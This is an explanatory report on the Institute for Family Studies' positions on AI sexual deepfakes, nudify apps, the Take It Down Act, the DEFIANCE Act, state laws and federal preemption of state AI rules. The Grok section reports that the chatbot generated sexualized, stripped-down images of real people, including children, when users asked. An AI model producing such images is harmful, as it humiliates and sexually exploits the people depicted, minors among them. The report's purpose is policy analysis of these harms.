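# The Institute for Family Studies on AI sexual deepfakes, nudify apps and the Take It Down Act

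## What IFS is and how it describes the harm of sexual deepfakes

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) is a US think tank that studies marriage, family life and child welfare. Since 2024 it has taken positions on sexual deepfakes, the realistic fake nudes and sexual videos of real people that almost anyone can now make with AI. Its published work on them is limited to one endorsement of a federal bill, one essay, and passages in policy briefs and polls.

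The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a think tank, plans to publish original reports, draft model policies and evaluate how technologies such as AI affect American family life, according to *Family First Technology Initiative*, a page on its technology program. IFS says its work on children's online safety has led to more than a dozen laws around the country. Michael Toscano, a senior fellow, directs the program and endorsed the Take It Down Act, the federal law on removing sexual deepfakes, while it was still a bill. Jared Hayden also writes on technology policy for IFS. Grant Bailey, a research fellow and the editor of IFS Insights, wrote the deepfake essay, which is IFS's fullest account of how sexual deepfakes cause harm.

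A sexual deepfake is a realistic nude or sexual image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI. A nudify app is an app or website that turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Nonconsensual intimate imagery is a broader term for nude or sexual images of an identifiable person, real or AI-made, published without that person's consent. Sexual imagery of minors is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-made imagery based on photos of real children. Sextortion means demanding money or more images by threatening to release sexual images, real or fake. Most published statistics mix real and fake images, which causes a good deal of confusion.

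### Bailey's account

Bailey's essay for the Institute for Family Studies, *The Deepfake Deluge is Coming, and Kids Are a Major Target*, is undated. He wrote it in 2025 at the earliest, because he cites FBI data for 2024 and says that three states had passed an App Store Accountability Act, a law that makes app stores check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app.

He opens with Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas. On October 2, 2023, she woke to many messages from friends saying that nude images of her were circulating among her classmates. She had taken no such pictures. A classmate was responsible for the fakes, and doctored images of nine other girls at Aledo High School also spread that day.

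A stranger sent Elijah Heacock, of Kentucky, fake nudes of himself and demanded $3,000. Heacock tried to borrow the money from friends, raised $50, and died by suicide at 16. Bailey attributes the death to his fear that his family and peers would see the images. CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes* confirms that the blackmailer used AI-made pictures.

The two cases involve the same technology but otherwise have little in common. Berry's images came from someone at her school, and Bailey mentions no demand for money. Heacock's came from a stranger running a blackmail scheme. Bailey puts both teenagers on one "growing list of deepfake victims", and grouping them together causes a problem later when he cites statistics.

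Bailey says fake sexual images spread from celebrities to classmates because they became easier to make. People have doctored nude photographs since at least the 1990s, but the work took skill and time and needed a large audience to be worth the effort, so until the early 2010s the targets were mostly famous. In 2017 an anonymous forum user posted a video in which machine learning had placed an actress's face on a pornographic performer's body. The user took requests for more, then released the face-swapping software to the public. Within a few years, websites could digitally undress any woman, and victims no longer had to be famous. Bailey mentions an artist with a small following who noticed in 2024 that one fan had posted thousands of fake images and videos of her, many of them pornographic. Sergio Alexander, a researcher at Texas Christian University, gives a similar account in an interview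 used by Hollingsworth (2026) in *AP report*, saying that making a realistic fake took some technical skill until the past few years but can now be done with an app.

The "deluge" in Bailey's title is mainly a forecast about video. He writes that fake nude photos are already easy to make, while fake videos have mostly been too difficult for ordinary users. He expects that to change very soon, because hobbyists keep simplifying the process and now have access to powerful free models. He seems to be right about the direction of change. By August 2026, Banerji (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*, described students making fake videos as well as fake images of classmates and teachers. She gives no count of either, so the size of the shift remains uncertain.

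The evidence on realism is better. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK hotline for reports of CSAM, used to recognize many AI images by their overly polished look. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this stopped working in 2025, because many AI images are now grainy, badly lit and ordinary, like real photographs. Alexander told Hollingsworth that victims shut down partly because they see no way to prove that a picture is fake.

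Bailey does not lay out a sequence, but his account implies one, and it is a useful way to sort what IFS proposes and what the law does:

1. A photo of the victim is available, usually an innocent one.
2. Someone obtains a tool. Bailey says nudify apps appear on and off in the main app stores, often in the guise of harmless face-swapping apps, and that buyers can also commission fakes through online marketplaces.
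3. That person makes the image.
4. He or she publishes it, or in a sextortion case threatens to.
5. A platform removes the image, or a school or court punishes whoever made or shared it.

Bailey writes most about the early steps, and his own remedies (keeping children's photos offline, app-store laws) apply to those steps. His only comment on the fifth step is that legislators of both parties are at work and that the country needs more such work. He never names the Take It Down Act.

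### How common it is in schools

Bailey offers no figure for schools. The best-known figures come from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil liberties online. K-12 Dive reported that in 2024 CDT surveyed nationally representative samples of public school teachers and parents of students in grades 6 to 12, and of students in grades 9 to 12. According to Government Technology, 15 percent of the students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school in the past year. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) gave teachers a definition that covers any video, photo or audio recording that falsely shows such a person "in a sexually explicit or intimate manner" without consent. This is slightly wider than the definition above because it includes audio.

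Two larger numbers from the same research are easy to misquote because they don't count only sexual deepfakes. In Marketplace's *Illicit sexually explicit deepfakes are becoming a problem in schools* (2024), CDT's Elizabeth Laird says that 39% of students had heard of nonconsensual intimate imagery of someone at their school, but that figure includes authentic images as well as fakes. In *Students Are Sharing Sexually Explicit ‘Deepfakes.’ Are Schools Prepared?*, Langreo (2024) reports that 40% knew of a deepfake of someone at school, but that figure includes deepfakes that weren't sexual.

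Having heard of an incident is also a weak measure, because one incident in a school of 1,500 can produce 1,500 students who have heard of it. Questions about people the respondent knows get closer to the number of victims. *More Teens Than You Think Have Been 'Deepfake' Targets* (Banerji, 2025) covered a survey in which one in ten teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they "personally know someone" targeted by a deepfake nude, as did one in eight of the whole sample, aged 13 to 20. One in 17 said they had been targets themselves. If that rate holds for schools generally, an ordinary class of 25 or 30 has one or two victims. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against the sexual exploitation of children, asked about the makers instead. In its *Understanding Deepfake Nudes and Other AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), about one in ten minors knew friends or classmates who had used AI to generate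 nudes of other kids. These findings support Bailey's basic claim that the targets now include ordinary schoolchildren.

Hollingsworth also cites a more dramatic statistic, which deserves less weight. According to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the national tip line for child sexual exploitation, reported AI-generated abuse images rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 440,000 in the first half of 2025. But EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) cautions that these figures count tips, not unique images or victims, and that many of the tips do not establish that AI was involved. The figures also do not show how many cases began in a school.

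### Girls at school, boys in blackmail

In the school cases that reach the press, the victims are overwhelmingly girls, including ten in Aledo. Few reliable percentages exist for cases among students. The closest comes from the IWF, which found that girls made up 97% of the children in the AI-generated abuse imagery it assessed in 2025, but the largest age group in those images was 7 to 10, so the figure is a poor guide to high schools. CDT's polling shows that students are the people most likely to appear in sexual deepfakes at school and the most likely to share them.

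In the fall of 2025, AI-made nudes spread through a middle school in Louisiana. One of the girls in the images started a fight with a boy she accused of making fakes of her and her friends, and the school expelled her. The authorities charged two boys only afterwards. State senator Patrick Connick, who wrote Louisiana's new deepfake law, told Hollingsworth he believed the case was the first prosecution under it.

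Bailey describes only the harm from the image and its exposure. The adults in charge then harmed the Louisiana girl further. Her case is extreme, but research by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) suggests that schools are generally better at punishing than at helping. K-12 Dive reported that 71% of teachers said students caught sharing deepfakes had been referred to police, expelled or suspended for more than three days. Yet in CDT's *In Deep Trouble* (2024), both students and teachers said that schools offer victims few resources such as counseling or help with getting images taken down. Kristin Woelfel, a policy counsel at CDT, told Banerji that even the first reaction a student gets when reporting a deepfake can affect how he or she gets past it.

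The pattern by sex reverses in sextortion. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations identified at least 12,600 minors as victims of online financial sextortion between October 2021 and March 2023, and most were boys, according to FOX 4's *Sextortion cases led to alarming number of suicides, FBI says*. Bailey is right that teenage boys are the main targets of this crime, but that doesn't make them the main targets of deepfakes, because most sextortion seems to use real images. NCMEC describes the common pattern in its 2025 data, in which an offender uses a fake social media account to persuade a teenage boy to send a nude picture and then threatens him. The boy in FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026) had also sent real images. The IWF worries that gangs will use AI-made images for sextortion if they realize what the technology can do. Heacock's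 case is real but may not be typical.

### The FBI figure

In a passage about minors, Bailey writes that sextortion cases rose by 59% from 2023 to 2024, to 54,000. The number comes from the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report*, which counts complaints the public makes to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The report lists 54,936 complaints, up 59%, under the label "Extortion/Sextortion" in a chapter on cryptocurrency fraud. Bailey copied the figure correctly, but it counts complaints from people of all ages, and the label suggests that it includes blackmail with no sexual image. It also does not separate real images from fakes.

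The FBI's age table on that page can't be used to work out how many of the complainants were minors, because its rows add up to 97,327, far more than the stated total of 54,936. The report's figures for all types of extortion are more usable. People under 20 filed 6,540 of those complaints, about 14% of those that gave an age, while people aged 60 and over filed 12,618. The data for 2025 look similar. CyberScoop reported that the FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion reports that year and referred just over 5,700 of them to NCMEC, which deals with child victims.

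The FBI's publicity may explain Bailey's reading. Deseret News' *FBI targeting global sextortion rings amid teen suicide rise* (2025) cited an FBI press release to report that the number of victims had grown from 34,000 to 54,000, the same 59% increase. It also said that most victims are boys between 14 and 17. Together, the two statements suggest that tens of thousands of teenage boys were victims.

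NCMEC's figures are the better source for minors, and they also show a steep rise. NCMEC received more than 80,000 sextortion reports in 2025. About 50,000 concerned financial sextortion, and the 2026 count had already passed 40,000 by August, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026). NCJTC, a training center for criminal justice staff, puts the 2025 rate at 137 financial reports a day, 37% more than in 2024. These figures support Bailey's conclusion that the sextortion of minors is growing fast, although the number he chose does not. CBS News attributes to NCMEC a figure of more than 500,000 sextortion reports in a year, which is far higher than all of these and probably counts the much broader category of online enticement.

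### Deaths, and where the photos come from

Bailey writes that "many" of the boys whom sextortionists target take their own lives. The FBI linked at least 20 suicides to the 12,600 or more victims it counted up to March 2023, or roughly one in 630. NCJTC counts 36 teenagers who have died since 2021 as a direct result of sextortion. These deaths are terrible, and the true number is surely higher because some families never learn about the threats. But "many" is wrong as a description of what usually happens to a targeted boy, and believing it could do a frightened teenager real harm.

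Suicidal thinking is far more widespread than these deaths. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *Sextortion and Teen Suicide* describes a 2025 survey in which victims of sextortion were nine times as likely as other young people to have seriously thought about suicide and more than nineteen times as likely to have attempted it. It is hard to say how much of this difference sextortion causes, because a survey of this kind cannot easily establish whether the sextortion came first, and a teenager who is already struggling may be easier to blackmail.

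Bailey also writes that in "potentially every case" the source photo was either scraped from social media or exchanged privately through messaging apps. He cites no data, but the claim is plausible for most cases because a nudify app needs only an ordinary picture. CBS News' *AI "nudify" apps that can digitally undress any photo pose back-to-school risk* (2026) warned parents that a first-day-of-school snapshot is enough.

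But people who make these images can get photos of children in other ways. SC Media's *FBI warns of rising sextortion attacks targeting social media users* (2026) reported an August 2026 FBI warning that criminals were breaking into the social media accounts of adults and children to steal intimate pictures. They use leaked passwords, fake login pages and messages that pretend to be from customer service. They want real intimate images, which they can use for blackmail without AI, but they can copy the ordinary photos in an account just as easily. Schools and youth groups also publish pictures of children, which Bailey acknowledges when he asks them to drop their photo release waivers. And some of the people who make these images see the child every day and can take the photos themselves. Hollingsworth mentions a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who is charged with using AI to make CSAM of his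 students.

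## The Take It Down Act and why IFS endorsed it

IFS endorsed the Take It Down Act in a single paragraph by Michael Toscano, then its executive director, when senators introduced the bill in June 2024. The paragraph appears in the Office of Senator Capito's *What They're Saying*, a collection of supporters' statements. Toscano asks parents to imagine that someone has put their child's face into a pornographic video. The video spreads online and reaches the child's school, where classmates jeer at it or use it to feed a porn addiction. He considers the face the part of the body closest to a person's heart and soul, with something "ineffably spiritual and personal" about it. He calls taking its likeness for corporate profit, to win clicks for porn sites and social media platforms, "a fundamental violation of who we are".

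Toscano's argument is a moral one, and very little of it concerns the bill. He mentions neither the removal procedure nor free speech, and he gives no reason to expect that criminal penalties would work. Parts of the argument also fit the Act badly. If the wrong lies in taking someone's likeness, it is done once the image exists, but the Act punishes only publishing the image or threatening to publish it. And corporate profit explains little about a case like Elliston Berry's, in which a classmate was responsible for the fakes. The argument works better against companies that sell nudify apps, which the Act mostly does not regulate.

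Other supporters discussed the bill's text in more detail. The National Organization for Women, a feminist group, praised the 48-hour deadline and urged Congress to put protecting women ahead of the profits of companies that exploit them. The American Principles Project, a socially conservative group, wrote that Senator Ted Cruz had drafted the bill narrowly enough to respect the First Amendment. IBM, the technology trade association TechNet and the left-leaning Center for American Progress also backed the bill. More than 100 organizations supported it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Klobuchar Bill to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*. In a coalition that broad, IFS's endorsement probably made little difference.

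IFS returned to the bill in January 2025, when it reposted a congressional press notice, *Dingell, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). It appears to have published nothing about the Act's enforcement, the sexualized images that the chatbot Grok produced in the winter of 2025–26, or the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue.

The Senate had passed the Take It Down Act unanimously in the previous Congress, but the sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2025. Beck reports in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that Senator Cory Booker briefly slowed the bill over vague wording and criminal penalties that he thought might be too broad, then relented under public pressure. The Senate passed it again on February 13, 2025, the House followed on April 28 by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19. The criminal provisions took effect immediately. Platforms had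 until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process.

### What the Act makes a crime

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime, in certain circumstances, to knowingly publish an "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person online. The term comes from a 2022 law that lets victims sue over real images, and means an image showing a person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, the uncovered nipple of a female past puberty, sexual fluids, or sexually explicit conduct. The Act calls a sexual deepfake a "digital forgery", which it defines as an intimate image that was made or altered with AI or other software and that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell from a real one.

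Prosecutors must prove different things depending on the victim's age. For a fake of an adult, they must prove that the person did not consent to its publication, that the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and that it is not a matter of public concern. They must also prove that the publication caused harm or was intended to. For a fake of a minor, they need not prove any of this, but they must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire.

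That makes cases involving minors easier to prove in most respects but harder in one. A student who forwards a fake of a 17-year-old classmate out of curiosity, without meaning to humiliate her, may commit no offense under the Act, even if it badly hurts her. If she were 18, the harm alone would satisfy that part of the test.

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), an analysis by Congress's own research staff, counts seven separate offenses. The maximum prison terms are as follows:

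| Offense | Victim is an adult | Victim is a minor |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real or fake image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a fake image | 18 months | 30 months |

A threat to publish is a crime if it is meant to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. These provisions suit a case like Elijah Heacock's, because a blackmailer breaks the law by making the threat, even if he publishes nothing. Threatening someone with a fake carries a shorter prison term than threatening them with a real picture, which is odd, because Heacock's blackmailer had only fakes and the threat still worked.

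The Act's publication offenses exclude images that already count as child pornography, or as obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, under older federal laws with heavier sentences. Those laws mostly cover sexually explicit conduct, and simple nudity may not qualify. So for minors, the Act mainly adds coverage of fake images that show only nudity, which nudify apps typically produce.

The Act also exempts anyone who publishes a digital forgery "of himself or herself", which looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, the exception could protect a man who publishes a fake showing himself with his victim.

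### The 48-hour rule

The other half of the Act applies to covered platforms, which are websites and apps that serve the public and either exist mainly for content that users post or publish nonconsensual intimate imagery as a regular part of their business. The definition excludes broadband providers, email, and sites that mostly offer content they have chosen themselves, such as a news site with a comment section.

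A victim, or someone authorized to act for her, sends the platform a signed written request. The request must identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, state in good faith that she did not consent to its publication, and give contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces the rule and can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

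The Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether its removal rule covers deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service points out that the criminal provisions treat "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal provisions mention only intimate visual depictions. A court could conclude that Congress left deepfakes out of the rule. The opposite reading seems better, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The FTC has adopted that reading by sending warnings to nudify companies.

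### Berry's case under the Act

If the fakes that spread through Aledo High School in 2023 had appeared after May 2026, a student who posted one where classmates could see it would very likely have published a digital forgery of a minor with intent to humiliate her. He could in theory face three years in prison, but federal prosecutors rarely charge minors and usually leave them to state juvenile courts, so the federal offense would matter mostly as a warning.

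If he only sent the image privately to a friend, he may not even have committed an offense, because the Act does not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service notes that courts might use the ordinary meaning, to make something generally known, and decide that a direct message to one person does not qualify. In a case about Twitter's direct messages, at least one federal court has read publishing more broadly, but under a different section of the law. Teenagers often share pictures in private chats, so this question could decide a large share of school cases.

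The removal rule would help Berry more. She or a parent could report each image and expect a social media platform to remove it within two days, without having to prove who made it. But she would have to find the images first. She might need to report cropped or edited copies separately because they are not identical, and the platform could not delete a picture that a classmate had saved on his phone.

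The Act also would not apply when the classmate made the images, because it does not criminalize creating a sexual deepfake. It does not ban nudify apps either. Some states have gone further on both points.

Congress may have had constitutional reasons not to go beyond banning publication, since private possession can get more First Amendment protection. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) mentions an August 2026 ruling by a federal appeals panel that the First Amendment protects keeping AI-generated child abuse imagery at home if it depicts no real child. The ruling does not cover fakes of real people like Berry, who have a much stronger claim to legal protection. Still, it suggests that a federal ban on making images would be harder to defend in court than a ban on publishing them.

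### The dispute over false reports

The removal rule drew most of the criticism, some of it from people who work with victims. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns against nonconsensual intimate imagery, wanted to make distributing it a federal crime but objected to the removal provisions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also objected to them. Critics worry that people will file false reports against lawful material they dislike, and that platforms will remove it because checking is slow and expensive.

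Critics often compare the rule with copyright takedowns, which people already misuse to silence others. But copyright law has two safeguards that the Take It Down Act lacks. A person who knowingly misrepresents material as infringing can be liable for damages, and the user who posted it can file a counter-notice to get it restored. The Act also gives platforms more reason to remove images than to keep them, because they risk a large penalty for wrongly leaving one up but are immune from liability for removing a lawful one in good faith.

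The sponsors replied that the bill was narrow. The Senate Commerce Committee cited the requirement that a fake be indistinguishable from a real image, and the American Principles Project similarly argued that the bill was carefully drafted. This is a fair defense of the criminal provisions. The highest courts of six states have upheld comparable laws on intimate images, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the federal offenses share many of those laws' limits.

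But the critics mainly attacked the removal rule, which lacks some of those limits. It has no exception for matters of public concern, for example, so a platform could have to remove a newsworthy image that nobody could be prosecuted for publishing. The state rulings offer little guidance because those laws had no equivalent rule. Platforms might also invoke Section 230, which shields them from many claims over what their users post, and the Act leaves unclear how the two laws interact.

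Supporters argue more persuasively that victims cannot wait. Maurine Molak of David's Legacy Foundation, one of the groups in the coalition, wrote that a victim suffers every minute that people share and copy an image. A long verification process would defeat the purpose. That justifies a short deadline, but it doesn't explain why a user whose lawful picture was removed should have no way to get it back. A counter-notice procedure would do victims little harm if the image stayed down during the appeal. The most important fact here is how often people file false requests, and there seem to be no public figures on that yet.

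### Grok and the bikini problem

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photos. According to a July 2026 post on Techdirt's *csam* page, Grok produced images of people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise stripped down. Musk joined in, asking Grok to put him in a bikini and calling the result "perfect". As coverage of the images of children grew, he warned that people who used Grok this way would face consequences.

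The Act normally doesn't cover a fake of a woman in a bikini, because the image shows none of the body parts or acts in the Act's definition. Such a fake can still humiliate her, and many were clearly meant to. But the user who requests it commits no offense under the Act, and the woman has no right to have it removed within 48 hours. Fully nude fakes would qualify, but the removal rule was not yet in force that winter, so X had no duty under it to remove even those. Some of the images of children may have been illegal under older CSAM law even if they showed no nudity.

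Widening the definition would be difficult. If it included swimwear, people could demand the removal of ordinary beach photos by stating that they had not agreed to publication, which would make over-removal far worse. A narrower amendment could cover only images altered to remove a person's clothing for a sexual purpose, but platforms would then have to judge purpose within two days. There is no reason in Toscano's argument to draw the line at nudity, since putting a stranger's face on a body in a bikini also takes her likeness.

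It is also unclear who publishes an image made with Grok. A user types the request, but the chatbot can put the image on X in its public reply. The user could argue that xAI published it, and xAI could argue that it did not do so knowingly. Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make CSAM, and others have sued xAI, but those cases may never settle what "publish" means in the Take It Down Act.

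### Prosecutions and FTC action so far

Federal prosecutors had charged at least three people under the Act by July 2026. James Strahler, of Ohio, was the first to be convicted. He sent real and AI-made sexual images to women he had dated, their mothers and one woman's coworkers. He also threatened to send fakes to the women's families unless the women gave him real nudes. The US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty* lists more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

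Headlines attributed that sentence to the Act, but the Act can account for at most two of the 15 years. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, which carry much longer terms. Because he pleaded guilty, his case did not test the Act's definition of a digital forgery. Beck reports that the first victim could tell the images were fake because they looked glossy and mismatched and the body was not like hers. A defendant at trial might argue that a reasonable person would also have noticed.

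The other two men's cases are pending. In the US Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, prosecutors allege that Cornelius Shannon published at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women and that Arturo Hernandez published about 113 albums depicting about 50. Most of the known victims are famous, but Beck notes that one of Hernandez's albums reportedly used graduation pictures from a high school yearbook. Each man faces up to two years in prison.

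The government has also used the Act against websites. In June 2026 it seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of women, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. The department's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) describes a separate seizure that October, of a site that sold hacked intimate pictures of women and girls along with CSAM, and mentions neither deepfakes nor the Act.

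All of these cases involve prolific offenders or large sites. Beck doubts that the Act will do as much about isolated incidents among classmates or former partners. The record so far supports him, since none of the three prosecutions involves a school case like Berry's.

The FTC has moved more cautiously. Shortly before the May 2026 deadline it sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). When the rule took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one. In September it published instructions for victims, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act by early December.

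The FTC took its most aggressive step the day after the deadline, when it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. It wrote that the companies appeared to be violating the Act because they gave victims no way to request the removal of images on their platforms, but added that this was not a formal finding. The complaint is narrow, because a nudify company could resolve it by adding a request form and removing whatever victims report, and still sell fake nudes to customers who share them elsewhere.

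### The DEFIANCE Act

The Take It Down Act gives victims no right to sue the person who made or shared a fake. Courts have not settled whether the 2022 law on real images extends to deepfakes. The DEFIANCE Act would remove that doubt. Victims could sue anyone who knowingly makes a sexually explicit deepfake without consent, shares it, requests and receives it, or keeps it intending to share it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). They could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. They would have ten years to sue from the day they discover the image or turn 18, whichever is later.

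The bill comes closer to Toscano's argument than the law he endorsed because it covers people who make or request images. Labeling an image as fake would also be no defense. But lawsuits are a poor remedy for many victims. The Senate Commerce Committee, in arguing for the Take It Down Act, called civil action over intimate images impractical because it is expensive and slow and can force victims to relive the trauma. A teenage classmate who is sued is also unlikely to have $150,000. The threat of a suit may be more effective against adults with money or businesses that make deepfakes to order.

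The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on January 13, 2026, but the House has not voted on it. Paris Hilton, who has said that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol on November 17 to press for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). Fight for the Future's campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters will have to start over if the House does not act before Congress adjourns.

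## State deepfake laws and IFS's opposition to federal preemption

States began passing laws on sexual deepfakes years before Congress did, and some of these laws cover conduct that the Take It Down Act does not, such as making a deepfake or running the app that produced it. IFS's main work on these laws has been to defend them against federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws or bars states from making their own.

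### Where state laws go further

More states have acted on AI-made CSAM than on any other kind of deepfake. In June 2025, *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids* (Tutor, 2025) counted 38 states that had updated their CSAM laws to include AI-generated content. Tutor works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank allied with IFS on this issue. IFS's own survey of state AI laws, *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), put the count at 45 by March 2026.

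In 2025, North Dakota's HB 1386 extended the state's ban on possessing child pornography to computer-generated images, according to the North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026), a memo for one of its committees. Possession is a felony, and a more serious one if the person has 20 or more images or the child shown is under 12. Parts of such laws may not survive in court, according to the memo, because in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images of children who do not exist, on the grounds that making them abuses no real child. Courts have consistently treated altered pictures of identifiable children as illegal, so the new laws are more likely to be upheld when the victim is a real student.

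Hayden counts 22 states that criminalized sexual deepfakes of adults between 2023 and 2025. The true total is higher because his count omits earlier laws, such as Virginia's from 2019. Most of the 22 punish people who publish or distribute a fake, much as the federal Act does. Texas also makes it a crime to produce a sexual deepfake of someone without consent, even if the maker never shares it. North Dakota punishes anyone who creates or possesses a "surreptitiously created" sexual image without the depicted person's consent, but that wording fits a hidden camera better than an AI tool, so a prosecutor might struggle to apply it to a fake.

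California, for example, lets victims sue. In 2025 its governor signed AB 621, which expanded civil remedies for deepfake pornography, according to Center Forward (2026), a policy group. Hayden says the law also covers platforms that knowingly or recklessly help spread a deepfake, including by leaving it up after someone notifies them. Platforms may still argue that Section 230 protects them.

Only a few states put duties on websites and apps. Texas's SB 441 requires AI apps, websites and platforms to take down a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request. Another Texas law requires sites that offer tools for making sexual material to check users' ages. Minnesota legislators have considered the most direct approach, a ban on AI nudification. Their bill, HF 1606, was before the state House in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 24 2026* (2026). Such a ban would apply before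 anyone has made an image, which is when Grant Bailey, in his essay for IFS, suggests prevention should start.

### Would the moratorium have "swept away" these laws?

On May 22, 2025, the House passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Toscano and Bailey criticized the moratorium the next month in the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*. They wrote that it would "sweep away numerous laws, in blue and red states" against using AI to make pornographic deepfakes, including child pornography. They did not name any deepfake law that it would block, and they did not mention its exceptions.

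The House text barred states from enforcing laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted any provision to the extent that violating it carries a criminal penalty. It also exempted generally applicable laws, meaning those that treat AI the same as other technology that does a similar job.

State laws against AI-made CSAM are overwhelmingly criminal, so the first exception would have preserved them. It would also have preserved most laws on fakes of adults, since Hayden's survey describes most of those as creating criminal penalties. The claim was therefore wrong about how the House text would have affected laws on child pornography, which Toscano and Bailey chose as their gravest example.

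It was closer to right about civil laws. A right to sue over AI-made images, or a duty on nudify apps like the one Texas imposes, carries no criminal penalty and might have been preempted. If a state statute contained both a crime and a right to sue, the state could have lost only the right to sue. Much would have depended on drafting. A state could have defended a law against all faked nudes, including those made by hand in Photoshop, as generally applicable, but a law that singled out AI would have been harder to defend. States could also have argued that punishing a person for posting a picture does not regulate an AI system, and courts might have taken years to settle that question.

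The Senate rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Tutor explains that a state accepting new funds from a $42.45 billion program would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws, and could have lost money already promised to it if it refused. She thought laws on nudify apps were at risk because the bill defined "automated decision systems" so broadly that the term covered nearly every modern algorithm. She added that California could afford to turn the money down, but a small state could not. This is a better argument than the one IFS made, because a state with a good claim to an exception might still have dropped its law rather than risk its broadband funding on a court case.

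Toscano and Bailey fairly present the case for federal preemption. Supporters said that the United States needed to develop AI quickly to compete with China, that state rules could slow the work, and that Congress would eventually pass a national standard. Some also said that existing laws were enough. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE, 2025), which campaigns against pornography, reported hearing that general child protection laws were sufficient, and replied that dangers specific to AI require their own rules.

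NCOSE has the stronger argument on deepfakes. Dozens of legislatures rewrote their CSAM laws, presumably because they doubted that the old wording covered AI images, and many intimate-image laws were written with real photographs in mind. But supporters of the House text had a good answer to IFS's particular claim, because the text let states keep their criminal laws and Trump had signed the Take It Down Act three days before the House vote.

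In late June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium that would have exempted laws on child safety, CSAM and the use of a person's likeness if those laws did not place an undue burden on AI. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

### The IFS polls

IFS has used polling more than legal argument to oppose preemption. It ran three surveys in 2025 with the polling company YouGov and a fourth, much larger one with a different company. It published the second as *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* and the third as *Poll*. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) covers the fourth.

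| Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,000 surveyed; results cover the 763 who voted in 2024 | Support or oppose a federal law to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55% opposed, 18% supported, 27% not sure |
| September 2025 | 2,000 voting-age Americans | Which should Congress put first: preventing state AI laws that "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth", or passing guardrails to protect children from harms such as "addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide" | 90% chose guardrails |
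| November 2025 | 1,000 | Support or oppose Congress using "a military spending bill" to stop states from regulating AI | 57% opposed, 19% supported, 24% not sure |
| December 2025 | About 6,200 voters, nationally and in six states | Whether states should be free to set rules for how people and businesses use AI | 62% of voters nationally agreed |

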